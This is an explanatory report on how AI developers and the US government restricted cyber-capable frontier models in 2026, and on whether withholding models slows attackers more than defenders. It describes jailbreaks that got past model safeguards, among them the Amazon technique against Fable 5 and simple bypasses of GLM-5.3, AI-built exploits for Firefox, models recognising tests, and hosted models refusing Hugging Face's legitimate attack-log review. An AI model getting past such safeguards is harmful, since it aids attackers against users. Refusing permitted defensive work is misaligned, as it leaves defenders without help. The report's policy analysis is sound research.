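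Anthropic has since widened access to those abilities without opening them to everyone. In August it expanded access through security companies and created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme with published rules. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version as available only to vetted users in security and biology.

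### What Glasswing found and fixed

In a second *Project Glasswing* (2026) post, on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used this flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a bank. The library's maintainers had fixed it before Anthropic described it.

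Mozilla provides the best evidence of any partner, because it both found and fixed the flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The total of 10,000 is harder to judge, because most of those flaws are in the partners' own systems and Anthropic gave no total for the partners' repairs.

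The model also did well in outside tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's *cyber ranges*, simulations in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The security company XBOW tested the model on attacks against websites and called it a significant step up. These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, though a simulation may lack the alarms and staff that protect a real company.

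Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious. By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

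By 2 November Anthropic had a list of 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, across all levels of severity and all its models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, many without an outside review because maintainers had asked for the raw findings. It knew of 629 repairs, about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. The true share may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. A repair protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic does not know how many have.

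These figures weaken the case for Glasswing but don't refute it. A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and the model found flaws far faster than people could check and fix them. But if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have found many of the same flaws while the maintainers were just as busy.

The security company VulnCheck complained in June that outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic's public record of findings listed only 27 fixed flaws almost three weeks after it opened. Anthropic withholds details to give maintainers time for repairs, normally 90 days. In the meantime, it publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that the details haven't changed. By November, public catalogues of flaws contained 733 entries for the findings, though some findings appeared in two catalogues.

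### GPT-5.4-Cyber and verified users

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive security work. It refuses fewer security requests than the standard model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what a model can do to verifying who is using it.

OpenAI planned to expand its cyber defense program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Applicants had to prove their identity, and OpenAI monitored how they used the model. Participants included US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI also gave the model to the government institutes CAISI and AISI so they could test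 its hacking abilities and safeguards.

OpenAI extended the approach to its next models. It said that verified defenders get fewer refusals from the ordinary GPT-5.5, and it made a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber for users with more specialised needs. The results are harder to assess than Glasswing's because the work was spread among thousands of users.

Anthropic first chose a few large organisations whose software many people use, while OpenAI accepted many more people and relied on checking them. Each additional user adds to the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each user had a one in a thousand chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5% with 50 users, 18% with 200 and 95% with 3,000. A small group can leak too, as happened when contractors got hold of a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Both companies hosted their models, so they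 could cut off a user once they noticed a leak.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

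American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country, even if the person is in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter contained no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic supposed that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The company thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

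Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. On this account, the added risk was close to zero because an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

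Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it told Anthropic that exporting either model no longer required a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

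It is hard to say whether the order was justified, because only Anthropic has given a detailed account, and it had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Officials had some reason for caution. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and someone had got past one filter almost at once. Officials could not know that weekend whether a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one. But this doesn't explain why they banned foreigners in particular, since an American attacker could have used the same jailbreak.

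Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not made the order public. It calls on the Commerce Department to explain the threat, say what a company must do to remove it, and indicate whether other models might face similar limits. It argues that without wider safety rules, the department may have no choice but to issue private, one-off orders, which leave industry and the public uncertain.

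### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

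OpenAI complied on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that it started with 20 partners and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI executives could not share details of how the White House was choosing customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Rejected applicants therefore did not know what criteria they had to meet and could not easily tell whether OpenAI or the government had turned them down.

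OpenAI took part in the process but objected to it. In a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders and partners abroad. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, the former AI czar, warned that the country was abandoning its strategy for winning the AI race "at our peril".

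The restriction lasted about two weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted it. A White House official said this was not an approval, because OpenAI had never needed one. OpenAI released the models to the public the next day. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with officials and praised the government's technical ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

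The official described a request that OpenAI could in principle have refused. But two weeks earlier the government had sent a letter cutting off access to a competitor's best models, so OpenAI had good reason to comply. An informal request is also hard for a court to review, because there may be no formal decision for a rejected customer to challenge.

### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. He said the company's misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his statement but conflates the pause with a separate decision to delay the start of training for the next model by at least six weeks. The training delay could end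 in January, while the release pause has no set end date and will last until Anthropic has improved its classifiers.

Anthropic made this decision alone. Existing models stayed on sale, and the company could still give a new model to selected users because the pause covers only general release. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward rules he wants Congress to impose on every leading developer. He hopes other companies will copy them in the meantime, partly because talented people prefer to work for a company with responsible practices.

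Anthropic sets the standard for its classifiers and will judge when they meet it. If it resumes releases in a few weeks, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company gave in to commercial pressure, unless it publishes the test results or lets someone else confirm them. It has brought in outside evaluators, including METR, who could confirm them.

### Who chose, and who went without

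Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both among the first partners, sell security products. A competitor without the model would find fewer flaws in its own software and have less to offer its customers, whether or not competition law allows Anthropic to refuse it access.

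Anthropic can reply that somebody had to choose, and that it chose by the damage an attack would do. That is a reasonable way to decide who needs help most urgently, but it favours established companies over newcomers, even if nobody intends it to, because an attack affects the most people when it hits a company with the most users. Anthropic seemed aware of this problem in April, when it suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for this kind of work in the medium term.

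Smaller defenders benefited indirectly. A rural hospital that runs Linux is safer once it installs an update that fixes flaws in Linux, but nobody in Glasswing was checking the hospital's own systems. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Even if the total were only 200,000, two hundred members would be one in a thousand. OpenAI's scheme did more for small teams because individuals could apply from the start.

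Other countries were in a weaker position. All eleven partners that Anthropic named in April are headquartered in the United States. The June expansion reached more than fifteen countries, but ten days later the US government shut all foreigners out. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for such bodies. When access to Mythos 5 returned, American organisations got it first. A European power company that had rebuilt its security work around the model would have learned that it could lose access because of a US government decision unrelated to its own conduct.

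Critics also suspect commercial motives. Free credits bring in customers, who then have to pay. Anthropic later priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for its developer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcements of 30 November.

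The evidence for this suspicion is mixed. A company loses sales when it withholds a model from most of its customers, and outsiders such as Mozilla confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws. The newest version costs $8 and $40, about a third of the original price, so Anthropic has not used the restriction to keep prices up. The rise in the share price on one morning could have had many causes. None of this proves that Anthropic acted purely for safety, but its motives would matter less if it had to follow rules that someone else had written.

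After the June order, customers of Fable 5 lost access without notice, whereas Windsurf had complained the year before about getting five days. People who had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it. Advocates of restriction can answer that the ability to cut off access within hours is the main reason to host a dangerous model instead of publishing it. Both points are right, so the important questions are who may cut off access, on what evidence, and how soon they must justify it.

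### Proposals for fairer rules

Anthropic has answered some of these criticisms by publishing criteria. Since October, its *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access, each with its own requirements.

| Level | Who can apply | What they can do | What they must show | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Respond to attacks, analyse malicious software, check flaws | Identity, a description of their security work, and secure login for organisations | Two days |
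| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Carry out authorised test attacks and write code that exploits flaws | Background checks, plus evidence of skill such as certificates or accreditation | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access cannot meet | None |

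This way of granting access is much fairer than lobbying. An independent researcher can get Mythos 5.2 with an ordinary paid account and a passport. A small testing company without the usual accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can provide public information about its services and a recent piece of work. Users have to let Anthropic store their data by default, which some organisations cannot accept.

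Applicants still have little recourse against Anthropic. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but the published rules describe no appeal to anyone else. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can withdraw access in its "sole discretion". A company is entitled to act quickly when it suspects an attack, but it could still let an outside reviewer hear the customer's side within a few days. The independent body that Anthropic suggested in April could do this.

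The three levels depend on a user's occupation. Restrictions could instead depend on a model's test results. An official tester might require restricted release once a model can complete a difficult simulated attack that no widely available model can. The restriction would end when widely available models can also complete it, or when the new model's safeguards pass an agreed test. The government never gave a condition for ending the restriction on GPT-5.6. This approach would require good tests, however, and models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

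Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a framework for judging jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low for what it added, if Anthropic's tests are right, and low for breadth. But it would probably score high for ease of use, because it involved little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

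If evaluators averaged the four scores, they might rate a harmless but easy trick as fairly serious. It would make more sense to ask first whether the jailbreak adds anything, and to score the rest only if it does. Since the companies drafting the framework would also be subject to it, a government institute should do the scoring.

Amodei wants the government to have a formal role. He suggested that legislation could give a federal standards centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted, according to CyberScoop. This would replace private letters and informal requests with an institution that Congress and the courts can supervise. That would be better for companies and their American customers, but an American law would not necessarily protect anyone abroad.

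Allies and public bodies currently depend on goodwill for access. NATO, ENISA and the British institute got it because companies chose to give it. After the June order, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for joint research. Even a contract with Anthropic would not have protected the other three institutions' access in June, because the company has to obey an export order. A guarantee would have to bind the US government too, for instance through a standing exemption for named allied institutions that meet the same security requirements as American ones.

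Anthropic requires Specialized Access for the most sensitive work, and it reviews every application with the US government, whatever the applicant's country. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid with this access must describe its plans to Anthropic, and US officials will have a say in the decision.

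## Whether withholding a model slows attackers more than defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest models in 2026 so that defenders could fix software before attackers had anything comparable. This works only if attackers wait longer than defenders for a good enough substitute, such as a rival model or a stolen copy. The dispute is therefore largely about who can get a substitute and how soon. If attackers get one first, the restriction mostly delays the defenders its developer wanted to help.

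### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 for judging open models by their marginal risk. A model that writes convincing phishing emails adds little risk if a dozen others already write them. According to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Kapoor's group traced both the benefits and the harms of open weights to two features: users can customise the model, and nobody can easily monitor those users.

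Marginal risk is hard to calculate in practice because evaluators first have to agree on what attackers can already do. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague. A spy agency can already do far more than a teenager. Zhang proposes describing an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and available time before testing the model.

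In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked a similar question about publishing AI research. They considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could understand and apply it. They also considered how many more people would start working on a defence after publication, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to spread. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can write one fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that AI research works the same way.

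### Commey's model of substitutes

Commey turned some of these factors into a mathematical model with three groups. When a developer withholds a model, skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the weights, distil the hosted service, buy access through a middleman or switch to a foreign model. Unskilled attackers mostly can't do these things. Defenders are the many people who maintain software or protect an organisation's computers, often with little money.

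When a developer withholds a model, skilled attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate λS per year and defenders at a rate λD. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where λ is that group's rate. Releasing the model helps a group only if it would otherwise still lack a substitute. If the model is worth *q* units of capability to the group, release raises its expected capability at time *t* by *q* × e^(−λ*t*).

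In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers find a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and the model is worth 1.10 to them. After one year there is a 39% chance that they still have no substitute, so release adds about 0.43. Defenders find a substitute at a rate of 0.70 a year, an average wait of 1.43 years, and the model is worth 0.95 to them. There is just under a 50% chance that they still have no substitute after a year, so release adds about 0.47.

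Release helps defenders slightly more than attackers, but this depends on the date. At first, it adds more to attackers' capability because the model is more useful to them. By the same formula, defenders gain more only after about seven months, because by then more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. Someone mainly worried about the first few months would conclude from the same numbers that release helps attackers more.

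Commey also gives a case in which defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, at a rate of 1.5 compared with 0.2. The model is worth 1 to both groups. After one year, release adds 0.819 to the attackers and 0.223 to the defenders, so it helps attackers almost four times as much. Verified-access schemes such as OpenAI's try to create this situation by letting security workers apply for access, while criminals have to find another way in.

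Release gives unskilled attackers almost the full value of the model, unless somebody else has published a comparable one that they can download. They can't steal weights or run a distillation campaign, so the rate at which they find a substitute, λ, is close to zero and e^(−λ*t*) is close to one. In the baseline, skilled attackers gain only 39% of the model's value from release after a year, because they would probably have found a substitute by then.

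Withholding a model does not slow a state that already has an equivalent one, but it does deprive defenders of a tool. Withholding is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse by others to outweigh that loss.

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders before publishing it. Commey counts this head start as successful if the defenders put their protection in place before the public release and before skilled attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at a rate μ, skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate λS, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)). The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish first if both sides had unlimited time. The second factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

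Suppose defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the head start lasts one year. The defenders' chance of success is 11%. Making the head start permanent would barely change this, because the defenders are too slow.

### Which policy wins

Commey then compared four policies by their benefits to society minus their harms, giving later years less weight. The comparison covered 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, such as how fast attackers find substitutes and how badly unskilled people would misuse the model.

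| Policy | What the developer does | Combinations in which it is best | The same, with wider ranges for the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | Publishes immediately, with refusals built in | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the model on its own servers | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | Publishes immediately, with hardly any safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

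Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the arguments interact and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of the combinations. The 43.6% therefore mostly reflects Commey's choice of ranges and is weak evidence for open weights.

The ranking depends heavily on how much misuse by unskilled attackers is assumed. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of the combinations where Commey assumed the least such misuse, and in 38.2% of those where Commey assumed the most. The ranking also depends on the general benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition. Commey assumed that these are larger for open weights than for controlled access, and acknowledges that they affect the ranking at least as much as the speed of attackers does. So people who agree on whether attackers or defenders find substitutes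 first could still disagree about release.

The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which fits 2026 badly because a new open-weight model reaches both on the same day. If both groups wait six months on average for a substitute and the withheld model is worth as much to them as in the baseline, releasing it adds about 0.15 to attackers and 0.13 to defenders after a year. Withholding then makes little difference to either group by that date, and who makes better use of the open-weight model matters more.

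### How far open models lag in computer security

Nobody has measured how long skilled attackers take to get a substitute for a withheld model, as Commey admits. The nearest evidence is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, which is the longest that anyone able to run them would have to wait. The lag in general ability was about three months in early December 2026, but the lag in computer security was longer.

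AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how the British institute arrived at its figure of four to seven months. The institute gave 70 short tasks to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. A data analyst could do some of them, while others would normally require an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

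AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

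Measurements like these may overstate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result. If testers run more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to get the lucky early result.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, is a much stronger general model than GLM-5.2. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model's hacking ability less impressive.

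ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The strongest models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. One success in ten could be enough for a patient attacker, but nine failures on a real network might get the attacker caught. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

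Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a bigger step. The company trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That was higher than the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside testers were less impressed with GLM-5.3 but still found it strong. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

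*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compared GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, April's restricted model, because both can build a complete attack without human help. That places GLM-5.3 closer to the frontier than the lag of 6 to 7 months measured by Epoch AI, which would put it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, if counted back from its release. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has a reason to stress the danger of open models. However, the two comparisons measure different things, and a model can be unusually good at building attacks while scoring lower overall.

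In June, Anthropic expected other companies to take six to twelve months to match Mythos Preview. If its researchers are right about GLM-5.3, the first open-weight substitute arrived in less than three months.

### Whether safeguards on open models deter anyone

Commey's most successful policy was to publish the weights with safeguards, on the theory that skilled attackers will remove the safeguards but many unskilled ones won't bother. The baseline assumes that the safeguards deter 62% of unskilled misuse. By Commey's formulas, immediate open release beats controlled access only if the safeguards deter at least about 42%, with the other baseline numbers unchanged.

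GLM-5.3 may not have met that standard. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards. These rates cover only deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards, and some unskilled users would give up after a refusal. But instructions for such simple techniques can spread quickly.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had described several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out both systems, so only the model's trained refusals remain. Other open models seldom refused AISI's requests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI simply asked again.

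A developer can instead make the model worse at attacks. Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It is unclear how much difference this made. Before the model's weights were released, Ament, Edelman and Barry noted in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that early test results on Moonshot's site suggested it might still be stronger than GLM-5.3 at building attacks.

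Reducing a model's hacking ability is also difficult because customers want models that code well. In April the newsletter Interconnects guessed that a model could learn most hacking skills by becoming extremely good at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that guess is right, a company that keeps improving its model's programming will also improve its hacking, unless it works to prevent this.

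### Who can run the substitutes

An open model is easier to download than to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3. A state agency has these chips or can rent them, but a small hospital or the average teenage hacker probably doesn't have them. Users like these get a substitute for a withheld model only when someone offers a cheaper model or rents out access to the open one.

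Hardware became less of an obstacle during 2026. In April Interconnects argued that a model like Mythos was so expensive to run that only the best attackers would gain better tools from it. By late summer Interconnects was asking, in *GLM-5.3*, how "such a small model" could match the leading public American ones. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's size, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models within a year.

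The running cost is also low. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At about a dollar an attempt, the price of the model would deter few attackers, though they would have other costs, such as finding a target and avoiding the police.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about ordinary criminals with open models than about restricted models. Criminal hackers can direct teams of AI agents through each stage of a break-in, and if they run the model privately, no provider can see what they are doing. In Commey's model, unskilled attackers have almost no substitutes for a withheld AI model. But for hacking at the level of GLM-5.2, they have had one since June, so withholding another model of that strength no longer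 denies them much, though withholding a stronger one still could.

Defenders benefit from private copies too. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to review more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The team first tried leading hosted models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards treated the request as hacking. Running GLM-5.2 on its own servers let the team finish the review and kept the evidence away from outside companies.

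Commey doesn't treat this as proof that open models help defenders more. It is one case, Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and nobody has measured how often this happens. Verified-access schemes can reduce the problem, but an organisation can't wait two weeks for approval when an attacker is already inside its systems. Commey therefore suggests that essential services arrange emergency access or keep a tested private model ready.

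*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that users who can't get a restricted model may also move to services with less supervision. In a 2025 survey of 302 security leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that their staff were using AI tools the organisation had banned. This is reasonable evidence about office workers, but we can infer little from it about attackers, who would avoid supervision anyway.

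### Distillation and other routes

Skilled attackers may not have to wait for an open release if they can distil a hosted model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2. A suspicion based on similar behaviour is weak evidence, because models trained on similar data can resemble each other.

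Distillation can't easily explain everything Chinese companies have achieved. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, and the model's filtered successor came out only about two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai could have copied other models, but it also trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, which don't require a stronger model to provide the answers because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Interconnects attributes GLM-5.3's results mainly to Z.ai's skill.

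Keeping a model off the market could slow rivals if they mostly copied it, but if they mostly train their own, the developer gains only the time they need to do that. A criminal group would find a large distillation campaign difficult, since it needs many accounts and a lot of computing power. But once a company has run such a campaign and published the resulting model, the group can use that model without running its own.

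Some researchers doubt that Mythos's discoveries required Mythos. In June Axios reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security firm Aisle said its own AI system had beaten Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system, so it has an interest in the comparison. Anthropic's tests of the jailbreak behind the government's June order also supported that doubt, because weaker models found the same flaws.

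Repeating a larger model's discovery with a smaller model is easier than making the original discovery if the tester already knows which program contains the flaw. Checking one suspicious file is far less work than searching millions of lines of code. A fair comparison would give the smaller model the entire program, with no hints, and count its false alarms. If it still found the flaws at a similar cost, withholding the larger model would not have protected the program.

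### Whether defenders can fix software in time

A head start can help a well-staffed project fix bugs quickly. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes this partly to the model and partly to the developers' better methods for directing AI models and filtering out useless reports.

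Volunteer projects, which had repaired few of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, could not keep up in the same way.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also used a head start, letting selected security partners use GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should then have the model too. Two weeks is probably too short for most defenders. In Commey's baseline, they need nearly five months on average to deploy protection, and a two-week head start succeeds only about 9% of the time. If they needed two weeks on average, it would succeed about 62% of the time.

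A published fix can also help attackers. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix in its code before users receive the update. Ament and her colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered, and asked it to work out how to exploit the flaws. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. If a user had just opened the researchers' test page, the exploit would have copied a file from their computer.

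Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. In the newest versions, GLM-5.3 had to go beyond reading the fix and use a second, unpublished flaw to get round Firefox's other protections. The researchers told Mozilla, which fixed that flaw on 27 October. No provider's safeguards stopped the work.

Preparing the experiments cost over $100,000, so a beginner could not have done the same for $1,000 in September, though someone with the finished setup could have. The researchers also spent around $100,000 attacking Google Chrome and failed. They do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

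Still, this is a problem for helping defenders first, because each flaw they repair with a restricted model gives attackers another repair to study with an open one. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but GLM-5.3 took less than two days.

How fast each side can act also depends on the organisation. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delangue is right about a browser, where one repair reaches 200 million users automatically, but not about a hospital with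 old equipment that it can't switch off for an update.

In computer security, withholding a model for a few months can help if defenders use the time to fix widely used software and deliver the updates. Restricting it for much longer achieves less, because open models catch up and small defenders go without help in the meantime. Zhang reports that experts in early polls lean toward expecting an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. That supports giving defenders a head start, but it doesn't show that withholding can last.

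### Biology

The evidence about hacking doesn't carry over to biological weapons. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its security tests, and nobody seems to have published a comparable series of measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology.

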